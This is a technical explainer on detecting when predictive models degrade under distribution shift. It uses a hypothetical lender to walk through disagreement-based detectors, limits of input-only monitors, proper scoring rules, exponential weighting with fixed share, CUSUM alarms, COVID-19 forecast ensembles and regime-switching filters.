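An alarm from D3M is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that more disagreement means more error, but it requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on old inputs and κ is an upper bound on the total-variation distance between old and new inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Disagreement between two fixed models is such an event,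 so its rate can't rise by more than κ, and the condition can never be met.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The heart-disease records and the Camelyon17 slides of lymph nodes came from different hospitals than the training data. The CIFAR-10.1 photographs were collected later in an attempt to resemble those in CIFAR-10. The table shows how often four methods raised an alarm at a 10% significance level. The last method listed trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

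| Data and batch size | D3M | Detectron | Deep ensemble | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% | 15% |
| Heart disease, 50 | 69% | 82% | 64% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 40% | 37% | 33% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 | 74% | 83% | 68% | 4% |
| Camelyon17, 10 | 89% | 97% | 14% | 11% |
| Camelyon17, 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% | 59% |

D3M and Detectron detected the subtle change in CIFAR-10.1 far more often than the old-or-new classifier did. The old-or-new classifier did best on 50 heart-disease records. D3M's detection rate on the heart-disease data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 percentage points over ten runs, and fell to 25% with batches of 20. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods and needs more tuning.

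They also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more older patients, its accuracy clearly fell and every method detected the change. In both tests, the amount of change in the inputs correctly indicated whether the model had become less accurate.

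### A limit on every input-only monitor

Better critics would not help if the inputs carried no sign of the change. Sanderink describes this as a limit on any detector that uses only scores computed from the inputs.

Suppose a batch comes from one of two equally likely regimes, normal or changed, and a detector has to decide which. Its balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of normal batches it lets pass and the share of changed batches it flags. Guessing gives 0.5. The limit is

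balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + d) ÷ 2

where d is the total-variation distance between the inputs of a normal batch and those of a changed batch. The proof is short:

1. The scores depend only on the inputs, so the detector always gives the same answer for the same batch of inputs. Its alarms correspond to a fixed set of possible batches.
2. Let F be the probability that a normal batch is in that set, and T the probability that a changed batch is. F is the false-alarm rate and T is the detection rate.
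3. The balanced accuracy is [(1 − F) + T] ÷ 2, which equals [1 + (T − F)] ÷ 2.
4. T and F are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. By the definition of total-variation distance, T − F can't exceed d.

A detector that uses random draws, as D3M does, amounts to a random choice among deterministic detectors, so it can't beat the limit either.

If d = 0.2, balanced accuracy is at most 0.6, so a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate can catch at most 30% of changed batches. In practice, changed regimes are also rarer than normal ones. If one month in 20 belongs to a changed regime, then out of 2,000 months the detector would flag at most 30 of the 100 changed ones and 190 normal ones, so at most about one alarm in seven would be genuine.

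If d = 0, the detector flags changed batches exactly as often as normal ones at every threshold, so its balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 0.5.

Because d compares whole batches, a small difference between the regimes in the distribution of single applicants can become a large difference between batches. Suppose that in the changed regime 10% of applicants come from a town that previously sent none, and the rest are distributed as before. For one applicant, d is 0.1. For a batch of 50 independent applicants, d is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995, because the batch almost certainly includes someone from that town. If batches have the same distribution in both regimes, d is zero whatever their size.

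A large batch can also provide less information than its size suggests. When applicants' scores are correlated, the variance of their average follows the same formula as the error of an ensemble with correlated members. With a correlation of 0.02, the average over 1,000 applicants is as variable as an average over about 48 independent ones. Small changes in the average score are then hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between months.

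The limit applies to confidence, disagreement, critics and measures of input drift, but not to monitors that use outcomes or information outside the inputs, such as the unemployment rate.

Sanderink doesn't claim that the d = 0 case is new. In a survey of methods for data streams, Gama and colleagues (2014) had already distinguished "real" drift (concept shift) from "virtual" drift (covariate shift) and noted that real drift doesn't show up in the inputs alone. Hinder and colleagues (2023) warned that a monitor that uses only a model's losses can also fail to match real drift. Sanderink's additions include an analysis of correlated scores and a test that compares visible and invisible changes.

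### The same photographs with different labels

For the visible change, Sanderink used 95 batches of 10,000 distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. A second model predicted the size of the classifier's error on each photograph, and the monitor averaged these predictions over each batch. The monitor distinguished the 78 batches on which the classifier's loss was more than twice its loss on undistorted photographs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955.

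To test a change the monitor couldn't detect, Sanderink kept the same 10,000 undistorted photographs and rearranged only their labels, in 95 different ways. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.458, its value with the original labels, to 16.26. The monitor's average didn't change, and its AUROC was exactly 0.500.

Other input-only monitors gave the same result. The table uses a different definition of failure, based on accuracy, so the first monitor's AUROC differs slightly from the value above.

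| Monitor | AUROC, distorted photographs | AUROC, only labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted error | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Average confidence | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| Disagreement between two models | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| Actual errors, using the labels | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results in the second column were guaranteed, because the first four monitors don't use the labels. As Sanderink acknowledges, these results check the theorem's logic and aren't separate evidence for it. The first column contains real measurements, but they come from the synthetic distortions on which most estimators do well.

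### What the lender can detect

In the hypothetical recession, the inputs don't change, so d is zero. The ensemble members' predictions don't change either, so estimates based on confidence or agreement stay the same as in good years.

Critics don't help either. Apart from sampling error, any critic disagrees with the lender's model equally often on old and new applicants, so the disagreement discrepancy is zero and the supposed limit on the error rate doesn't rise. The assumption behind ODD fails, because old and new applicants overlap completely and the model has become less accurate on them. D3M, set to a 10% false-alarm rate, would still raise an alarm in 10% of months, so the lender would have a 47% chance of at least one alarm in the first six months of the recession, the same as in any other six months.

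In a real recession, some applicants will usually have lost income or taken on debt, and if their applications record it, d is no longer zero. With 1,000 applicants a month, d might be close to 1. Sanderink found some support for this in data on a model that ranks stocks. Over 1,865 trading days, the average predicted error barely distinguished the days on which the ranking failed from the rest, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first five months of 2024, when the inputs had also shifted, the AUROC was 0.75. That period contains only 84 trading days, and Sanderink advises against relying on the signal.

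A change in the inputs also doesn't reveal how the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the lender opens its branch in the university town, an input-only monitor may raise an alarm even though the new applicants repay just as the models predict. For the Fannie Mae mortgages, a monitor could easily have detected the safer mix of borrowers in 2010, but a lender that relied on the 2006 model's own estimate would have taken the alarm as good news and missed that borrowers with the same records had become riskier.

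An alarm based only on inputs still gives the lender a reason to send more applications to an underwriter months before the first defaults. The lender should compare predictions with outcomes even if the monitor raises no alarm.

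## Scoring members as outcomes arrive

Six months after the recession begins, the lender can start comparing its ensemble members' predictions with what borrowers in the recession did. It can then learn which members should get more weight and whether even the best of them has become unreliable.

### Keeping a running score

The lender should score its members with a proper scoring rule, because other rules can favour a member that misstates the risk. Suppose 5% of applicants default. If the lender scores members by the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, a member that correctly predicts 5% averages 0.095. A member that predicts 0% for everyone averages 0.05, which looks better because lower scores are better. The Brier score ranks them correctly, giving the first 0.0475 and the second 0.05.

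Each month, the lender averages a member's Brier scores over the loans that have just matured. It then blends this monthly loss ℓ into the member's running score:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × ℓ

This gives an exponentially weighted average, in which older months count for less. Its half-life h is the number of months after which a result counts half as much, so λ = 2^(−1/h). A half-life of three months gives a λ of about 0.79.

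A shorter half-life makes the score respond faster to change but also makes it noisier. The table shows both effects on a running default rate, which is easier to picture than a Brier score. It assumes 1,000 independent loans a month and a default rate that jumps from 5% to 10%.

| Half-life | Typical noise in ordinary months (percentage points) | Recession loans made before the running rate moves halfway |
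|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.40 | 6,000 |
| 3 months | 0.23 | 8,000 |
| 6 months | 0.17 | 11,000 |
| 12 months | 0.12 | 17,000 |

Real noise is larger because borrowers share an economy, but it would have to be many times larger to hide a doubling of defaults. A short half-life therefore suits an alarm, but ranking the members takes longer. When the true rate is 5%, a member that predicts 6% has a Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one that predicts 5%, and the noise in one month's difference is about 0.00014. A six-month half-life cuts that noise to about 0.00003.

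### Turning losses into weights

After every round, the exponential-weights method multiplies each member's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the member's loss in that round, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η controls how much each loss changes the weights.

Suppose two members start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 2. Their weights become 0.5 × e^(−0.4) = 0.335 and 0.5 × e^(−1.6) = 0.101, which rescale to 0.77 and 0.23.

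Without a further correction, the weights depend on the sum of all past losses, however old. If the same losses recurred for 24 months, the worse member's weight would fall below one trillionth. If the two members then swapped losses, the newly better one would need another 24 months to regain equal weight.

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth solved this problem in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998) with a method called fixed share. In a common form of it, every member gives up a share α of its weight after each update, and the method divides the pooled weight equally among all members. With α = 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.74 and 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.05 = 0.26. (In the original form, members give their shares only to the others, which leads to 0.71 and 0.29.)

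Fixed share lets a member regain weight after a long period of poor performance. After 24 bad months, the worse member would still have a weight of about 0.07. If the members' performance then reversed, its weight would catch up with the other's in two months and reach 0.74 in three. The drawback is that the ensemble always gives some weight to a member that is doing badly.

The learning rate has to suit the size of the losses. Suppose the lender has replaced one of its five members with one that was trained on an earlier recession and predicts 10%. In the new recession, that member's monthly Brier score is 0.0900, and each of the others scores 0.0925. Each month, this difference of 0.0025 would change the ratio of their weights by only 0.5% with η = 2, but by a factor of 2.7 with η = 400.

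At that rate, with α = 0.1, the recession-trained member's weight falls to about 3% during the good years. As outcomes from the first four recession months arrive, its weight rises to 9%, 21%, 40% and 60%, and the ensemble's prediction rises from about 5.2% to 8.0%. By then the lender has made 9,000 loans in the recession.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Regret is the ensemble's total loss minus the total loss of the best single member. When losses lie between 0 and 1 and the user chooses η well, exponential weights with N members has a regret over T rounds of at most

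√(T × ln N ÷ 2)

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, and therefore under any distribution shift. With five members and 60 months, it is 6.9, or 0.12 a month, which is useless for a lender whose Brier scores run from 0.05 to 0.09. But the bound shrinks in proportion to the largest monthly difference between members' scores. If that difference never exceeds 0.01, the bound is about 0.001 a month.

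Fixed share has a similar guarantee against a harder comparison, the best sequence of members with a limited number of switches. With a well-chosen α, allowing one switch in 60 months raises the total bound from 6.9 to 15.8. Every further switch raises it more, so the guarantee is weak when the best member keeps changing.

Neither guarantee limits the ensemble's loss when every member fails. In the original recession example, all five members have the same loss, so their weights stay equal and the ensemble's regret is zero even though defaults have doubled. To notice the failure, the lender has to compare actual defaults with the number it expected, instead of comparing members with each other.

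### A CUSUM alarm

The lender could raise an alarm whenever a month's default rate exceeds some threshold, but this would miss a smaller rise that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the monthly excesses:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + observed rate − expected rate − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and is often set to half the smallest change worth detecting. The lender raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. It can choose this limit by checking how often the alarm would have gone off in past good years.

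In this invented run, the expected rate is 5%, the allowance is one percentage point and the limit is 3.

| Month of maturity | Default rate | Rate minus 6% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6% | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.4% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.2% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.1% | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 6.8% | +0.8 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 7.5% | +1.5 | 3.4 (alarm) |

No month reached 8%, so a threshold at that level would not have triggered an alarm. The CUSUM raised one after three moderately bad months in a row.

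In the lender's recession, the first month of loans to mature has a default rate of 10%, which adds 4 to the sum and triggers the alarm immediately, so the only delay is the wait for the loans to mature.

### Label delay and partial outcomes

The lender's six-month wait is its label delay, the time between a prediction and its true outcome. The delay exposes the lender to 6,000 recession loans and also weakens the regret guarantee, which assumes that each loss arrives before the next prediction. The lender can restore the guarantee by keeping six sets of weights and using them in rotation, one per month. Each set then learns from only a sixth of the data, so the regret bound grows by a factor of √6, from 6.9 to 17.0.

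The lender can't shorten the wait by scoring only the loans that have already ended. Some borrowers default in the second month, but nobody completes a six-month repayment schedule by then, so the young loans that have ended are all defaults, except for any repaid early.

A better remedy is to track a partial outcome, which is an early part or sign of the final outcome, and compare it with its usual value for loans of the same age. Suppose 3% of borrowers normally miss a payment within two months, and 6% do so in the recession. The lender could see the change after 2,000 loans instead of 6,000. If it stopped lending then, it would face 100 more defaults than planned instead of 300 more.

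Missed payments are a less direct measure of what the lender cares about, which is default. Some borrowers miss a payment through oversight and later repay, and others use up their savings before they miss one. With about 30 missed payments expected in 1,000 loans, and typical variation of about five, a rise to 40 could still be chance. The link between missed payments and default can also change. For example, if the lender starts offering payment holidays, missed payments may fall while the risk of default stays the same.

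Sanderink tested partial outcomes on a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. The final outcome for each day was the correlation between the predicted ranking and the ranking by actual 20-day returns. The partial outcome used only the first five days' returns, so it arrived 15 trading days sooner. Sanderink smoothed it with a half-life of 10 trading days and applied a CUSUM. The slower alternative was a running score of the final outcomes, with a half-life of 30 trading days.

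Sanderink identified 21 lasting falls in ranking accuracy with no unusual input drift beforehand, and treated these as concept shifts. At a matched false-alarm budget, the partial-outcome alarm detected 10 of them and the slower alarm detected 5. On the events that both detected, of which there were at most five, the partial-outcome alarm was a median of 25 trading days earlier. The shorter horizon explains only 15 of those days, and the other 10 probably come from the faster smoothing and the CUSUM.

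The counts may be optimistic, because all 21 events fall in the period that Sanderink used to set the alarm. In the later test period, the partial-outcome alarm still did better, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.685. Even the better alarm missed more than half of the events. The study is a historical simulation by a single author on one group of AI-related stocks.

Sanderink also tried to close the gap by combining the slow score with a same-day measure of drift. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the median improvement in timing was zero days.

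### Weighting COVID-19 forecasters

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a large public test of weighting forecasts by past performance. From April 2020 to May 2024, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and government teams and combined them every week. The CDC used the results in its public communications. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate for deaths. Most forecasts looked one to four weeks ahead, so the label delay was much shorter than the lender's.

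In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested whether the Hub should give better forecasters more weight. Each team submitted quantiles, such as the number of deaths it thought the true count had a 97.5% chance of staying below. The researchers scored these with the weighted interval score, a proper scoring rule that extends absolute error to quantiles. They divided each team's score by the score of a baseline forecast, which repeated the latest weekly count with a margin of uncertainty.

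The trained ensemble used the ten best forecasters of the previous 12 weeks, with weights proportional to

e^(−θ × relative score over those weeks)

At θ = 0 the weights are equal. At θ = 5, forecasters with relative scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would be weighted 82 to 18. Every week, the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks. The formula resembles exponential weights, but it uses an average over a moving window. Old failures therefore drop out completely, and a discarded forecaster can return without the need for fixed share.

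The researchers developed the method on forecasts up to April 2021. They then fixed its settings and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The table compares its average score with that of an equal-weight median of all the forecasters.

| | US, development period | US, new forecasts | Europe, new forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Deaths | Better | Better | Worse |

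From past data alone, the Hub would have concluded that training helped with both cases and deaths. The European result may have a separate cause. About half the European forecasters covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left some countries with only a few members.

### Why past skill was a poor guide to cases

In July 2021, the forecaster Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The performance of another forecaster, JHUAPL-Bucky, rose and fell similarly during the Omicron wave. In both cases, the trained ensemble increased the forecaster's weight just as its performance dropped.

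Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the best weights for each week, and found that they were only weakly related from one week to the next. No choice of half-life can fix that, because a running score is useful only if recent skill predicts future skill. Fixed share would have kept some weight on every forecaster, but it would still have shifted weight towards the best ones too late.

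Forecasters' skill was steadier for deaths than for cases. Reported cases rise and fall before deaths do, so forecasters could use them to anticipate a turn. For deaths, Karlen-pypm was consistently good despite being erratic on cases, and the trained ensemble beat the median in nearly every week. Cases had no comparably reliable early sign, and the forecasters with the best recent records often just extended the current trend. The lender also lacks an early sign when it assesses a new applicant, because no payment has come due yet.

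The trained ensemble also concentrated its weight. *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier version gave two forecasters about 80% of the weight in January 2021, then overshot the peak in Oklahoma. When the researchers later reran the case forecasts with a maximum weight of 20% or 30% per forecaster, the average score improved greatly, mostly around peaks. They chose these caps after seeing the results, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The Hub adopted a cap of 30% in January 2022.

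Errors in the outcome data caused a different problem. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of earlier deaths in a single week. About a third of that week's forecasts then predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. These forecasts did not affect the equal-weight median, but a trained average that gave them even a little weight produced an unreasonable forecast.

A median also ignores a small minority that is right. At the start of new waves, two or fewer forecasters correctly predicted the growth in cases. If four of the lender's members predict 5% and its recession-trained member predicts 10%, the median is 5%, the same as if a software fault made the fifth member predict 90%. A weighted median would match the recession-trained member's prediction only once that member held more than half the weight.

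The Hub's results also give little guidance on how much history to use. Ray and colleagues reported in 2021 that using every past forecast, instead of only the last four weeks, gave the best average scores, although the advantage for cases was small. Switching each week to whichever method had recently done best was worse than always using the full history.

### Confidence when the trend turned

Better weights would not have made the case forecasts reliable. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts. A 95% prediction interval should contain the eventual count 95% of the time, but fewer than 50% of the intervals did so as cases grew in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In November 2020, coverage of the Hub ensemble's 95% intervals fell below 50% across states and territories,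 even for forecasts one week ahead.

The baseline always predicted no change, yet it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling because it stated more uncertainty. The teams' intervals were too narrow when conditions changed fastest, which is the same overconfidence the lender faces. In September 2021 the Hub stopped including case forecasts more than one week ahead in its official ensemble, and in December the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts.

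The trained ensemble did no better than the median in this evaluation either. But LNQ-ens1, itself an ensemble, beat the Hub's ensemble on most measures. Its creators set the weights by hand each week based on the previous week's performance, though Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the weighting or something else explained its success. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record covers neither of the last two surges.

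### Later results for influenza

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the Hub's weighting formula to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions over three seasons in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. They capped each forecaster's weight at 30% and tried training windows of two, four and six weeks, each with a mean and a median. The table shows scores for four of the six trained ensembles relative to the equal-weight median, so values below 1 are improvements.

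| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, two-week median | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| National, six-week median | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| National, two-week mean | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| National, six-week mean | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| States, two-week median | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| States, six-week median | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| States, two-week mean | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| States, six-week mean | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

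In every season, at least one trained ensemble beat the equal-weight median, but the best one kept changing. The six-week median did worse than equal weights in the third season, after looking safe in the first two. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows work better when admissions change quickly, as they did in the third season, and long windows when trends are stable. To choose a window on that basis, a forecaster would have to know in advance which kind of season was coming.

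They conclude that the equal-weight median may remain the best choice until one trained method proves consistently better. At state level, the evidence for training is a little stronger than their conclusion suggests, because both two-week ensembles beat the median in all three seasons. But three seasons are few, and the gains in the last two were only 2–4%.

The lender has even less data to learn from, because it gets only 12 monthly results a year from one economy and may see only one recession in a decade. It should start with equal weights, change them slowly and cap the weight any member can receive. The running scores are still worth keeping for the CUSUM, which doesn't require one member to stay better than the others.

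### Choosing weights before the shift

An alternative is to choose weights that will hold up under a shift, without waiting for its outcomes. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, do this for models that are already trained. The user sets an acceptable loss τ for familiar conditions. The method then looks for the weights with the smallest κ, or fragility, for which

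loss after a shift ≤ τ + κ × size of the shift

for every possible shift in how common the outcomes are. Related methods protect against the worst shift up to a chosen size, so they require the user to guess how far conditions will move. This one requires only the acceptable loss. It uses the Brier score and measures the size of the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies haven't changed.

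For the lender, a rise in the default rate from 5% to 10% is a shift of 0.021. If all five members predict 5% and the lender sets τ at 0.06, κ is about 1.8, so the formula limits the Brier score in the recession to about 0.097. The actual score is 0.0925, so the limit is correct, but no choice of weights can improve it while the members agree.

If the ensemble includes the recession-trained member, the method would give it about 60% of the weight, which lowers κ to about 1.7 and raises the ensemble's prediction to 8%. The lender would be better prepared for the first recession loan, but in good years it would predict an 8% default rate for applicants who default at 5%, and so turn away profitable business.

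Cetinkaya and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed several robust alternatives on four collections of text, including online comments and news headlines. Their theory assumes that the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so it doesn't cover every kind of concept shift. The weights also stay fixed after release. The lender could avoid trading performance for protection in good years by moving weight to the recession-trained member only when it had evidence that a recession had begun.

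## Identifying the operating regime

The lender has to decide what counts as a change of regime so that it can shift weight to its recession-trained member as soon as a recession begins. It can list the conditions in which it trusts its models, infer the state of the economy from indicators, or judge from the models' recent performance.

### Three ways to define a regime

Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they designed the automated system, such as dry motorways in daylight below a certain speed. Outside those conditions, the system has to hand control to a driver or stop safely. The lender could likewise approve loans automatically only while unemployment is below 6%, interest rates are within the range in its training data, and the applicant lives in a region where it has lent before. Anyone can check such a list without a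 statistical model. But the list covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and it treats unemployment of 5.9% and 6.1% as different regimes even if the risk is almost the same.

Economists often treat the regime as a hidden state. They can't observe a recession directly, but they can infer how likely it is that the economy is in one from jobless claims and retail sales. A hidden Markov model assumes that the economy is always in one of a few states, that it moves between them with fixed probabilities, and that each state produces its own pattern of observations.

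The lender can also define the regime by its models' recent success. This measures what the lender cares about, but the evidence arrives late.

The three definitions can give different results. For example, the models may fail in a healthy economy if a competitor starts to lure away the borrowers most likely to repay, and they may keep working in a recession if the government supports people who lose their jobs.

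### Filtering two months of evidence

Each month, a hidden Markov filter updates the probability of each state in two steps. Let p be last month's probability of recession, and let L be how many times more likely this month's evidence is in a recession than in a normal month.

1. Predict: q = (chance that a recession continues) × p + (chance that one begins) × (1 − p)
2. Update: new probability = Lq ÷ [Lq + (1 − q)]

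Econometricians call this the Hamilton filter. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026) uses it with three states to separate calm, turbulent and crisis periods in financial returns.

In this invented example, the lender starts with a predicted recession probability of 0.10. Jobless claims then jump, which happens in 30% of recession months and 5% of normal ones, so L is 6. The updated probability is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.40. A recession continues into the next month with probability 0.90, and one begins after a normal month with probability 0.05, so the prediction for the second month is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39. Claims jump again in the second month.

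| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of recession | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Evidence for recession | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Updated probability of recession | 0.40 | 0.79 |

If the second month's evidence had pointed 6 to 1 towards normal conditions, the probability would have fallen back to 0.10.

If the lender gives its recession-trained member a weight equal to this probability, the ensemble's predicted default rate rises to 7% after the first month and 9% after the second. When the lender based its weights on outcomes instead, it made 9,000 recession loans before the prediction reached 8%.

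How quickly the filter detects a recession depends on its assumptions. These figures imply that recessions last ten months on average and start too often, after an average of only 20 normal months. If the lender sets both the starting probability of recession and the monthly chance of a new one at 1%, the same evidence gives recession probabilities of 0.06, 0.28 and 0.68 in the first three months.

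The filter also treats each month's evidence as new. If one wave of layoffs raises jobless claims in both months, the second jump is weaker evidence than a ratio of 6 to 1. In the model, a recession is also as likely to end in its second month as in its twentieth. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* acknowledges this limitation and cites evidence that the chance of a phase of American growth ending depends on how long it has lasted.

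Some well-known indicators are weaker evidence than they seem. The economics blog Econbrowser reports that real GDP grew in 19 of 45 official recession quarters. If we assume that it grows in 95% of normal quarters, growth is only about twice as likely in a normal quarter as in a recession quarter.

### Detecting a change without naming it

Change-point detection methods, such as the CUSUM alarm, test only whether the pattern in the data has changed. A Bayesian version keeps a probability for each possible number of months since the last change. Each month, this count either grows by one or resets, and a reset becomes more probable if the new month's data are unlikely given the data since the last change.

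The lender doesn't need a list of regimes or any record of past recessions to use this alarm. But the alarm doesn't identify which regime has begun, so the lender can't choose an ensemble member to rely on. *Scale or speed?* (2026), a study of market volatility, notes that its CUSUM can detect whether variation has risen or fallen but can't identify which of the study's three regimes applies.

The same study turns regime probabilities into alarms with a stricter rule. It smooths the probabilities and declares a switch only if a new state's probability is the highest, exceeds a confidence threshold, and remains the highest for a set number of observations. Each extra month the lender requires would prevent some false alarms, but the delay would affect another 1,000 loans.

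The lender could also just average an indicator over the last few months. A longer average is less noisy, but it's more likely to mix two regimes. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (2026) measures how hard this trade-off is with

κ = sσ² ÷ Δ²

where s is the chance of a switch in any month, σ is the indicator's noise and Δ is the gap between its averages in the two regimes. Telling the regimes apart takes about σ² ÷ Δ² months, so κ is the number of switches to expect in that time. In the lender's example, the economy switches in one month in 15 on average. If the noise is twice the gap, the lender needs about four months and κ is 0.27. If the noise is four times the gap, it needs 16 months and κ is 1.07, so the regime will probably have changed before the lender can identify it.

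### When no known regime fits

A hidden Markov filter divides all the probability among the states on its list, so it can assign near-certainty to a regime even when none fits, just as a digit classifier can confidently label a drawing of a shoe. Suppose an index of economic stress averages 0 in normal months and 3 in recessions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and reaches 10 in a pandemic. That month looks nothing like a recession, because the index is seven standard deviations above the recession average. But it is ten above the normal average, so the evidence favours recession by more than 100 billion to one, and the filter assigns recession a probability close to 1.

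The lender can catch this by also checking how likely the evidence is under the best-fitting state. Some methods build this check in. *Evolving Markov Chains* (2024) creates a new state when an observation fits none of the known ones. *An Online Non-Stationary Simulation Optimization Approach Based on Regime Switching* (2025) allows, at each new observation, for one more regime than it has found so far. The lender has no record of how its models perform in a new state, so falling back on underwriters is sensible.

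A single odd reading can also resemble a known state. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) demonstrates this with two states, centred on 0 and 5, and a batch of six observations that includes one outlier. As the outlier approached 5, the model came to treat it as a one-step visit to the state centred on 5. A model could therefore mistake an error in one month's jobless figures for a one-month recession.

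The number of regimes is also a guess. *ASRI* (2026), a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, describes a three-regime model in which one regime has a long-run probability of about zero.

### Labels that depend on hindsight

The filter uses evidence only up to the current month, while a smoothed probability also uses later evidence. The lender's filter gave a 0.40 probability of recession for the first month, but the second jump in claims raises the smoothed probability for that month to 0.75. If the second month's evidence had instead favoured normal conditions by 6 to 1, the smoothed probability for the first month would be 0.15. A chart of smoothed probabilities therefore makes recessions look clearer than they were at the time and removes many of the false alarms.

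The economist Marcelle Chauvet made this point about a widely used chart of American recession probabilities, in a note that appears in Pragcap's *clarifying the recession probability indicator*. The published figures are smoothed, but the live ones are very noisy and have exceeded 50% without a recession following. Chauvet and a co-author therefore required a probability above 80% for a couple of months before calling a recession. If jobless claims kept jumping every month, the lender's filter would reach 0.94 in the third month and 0.97 in the fourth, meeting that rule after 4,000 loans.

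Official recession dates arrive even later. According to *Business Cycle Dating*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the committee that dates American recessions waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. NBER says the committee announced in January 1982 that economic activity had peaked in July 1981. The committee had announced the end of the previous recession that same July, a year after it ended. These dates are useful for labelling old loans, but a lender that waited for the 1982 announcement would have made more than 5,000 loans between the peak and the announcement.

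Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, points out that even without smoothing, a filter uses future information whenever the analyst estimates its settings from the whole period and then tests it on part of that period. To test its filter fairly, the lender has to estimate the persistence, the entry rate and each state's typical readings using only data from before the test period. It should also use the economic figures as first published, because agencies later revise them.

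A state's meaning can change as well. The model only sorts months into groups, and an analyst then names one of them "recession". Nalewaik (2006) estimated such models on the data available at the time and found that their low-growth state had come to mean a long period of roughly zero growth instead of falling output.

### Regimes of the market and of the model

In the historical simulation of a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related stocks, Sanderink also compared market conditions with the model's own record. The data run from February 2016 to February 2025, and returns are measured relative to a Nasdaq-100 fund. Sanderink refitted the model every month on earlier data, with a 90-day gap before each test month, and fixed all settings using data up to the end of 2023.

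Sanderink chose the stocks knowing which companies later became important. This probably inflates the simulated returns more than it affects the comparison of regime signals.

Sanderink built a gate, a rule that turns trading on or off. It uses a score that is mostly a running average of how well past rankings matched actual returns, minus small penalties for input drift and for disagreement between the model and a second ranker. The table shows how well this score and several alternatives distinguished good days from bad ones. A day counted as good if the latest rankings with known outcomes correlated positively with returns.

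| Signal | AUROC, whole period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gate score | 0.721 | 0.671–0.775 |
| Recent success alone | 0.715 | 0.665–0.769 |
| Market volatility over 21 days | 0.596 | 0.532–0.661 |
| Average volatility of the stocks | 0.590 | 0.526–0.652 |
| VIX percentile | 0.449 | 0.381–0.510 |

The VIX measures the volatility investors expect in American shares, and its percentile ranks each day's value against the past year's. In an earlier preprint, *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink (2026) calls this percentile a worse than random signal, but the data don't support that because the interval includes 0.5.

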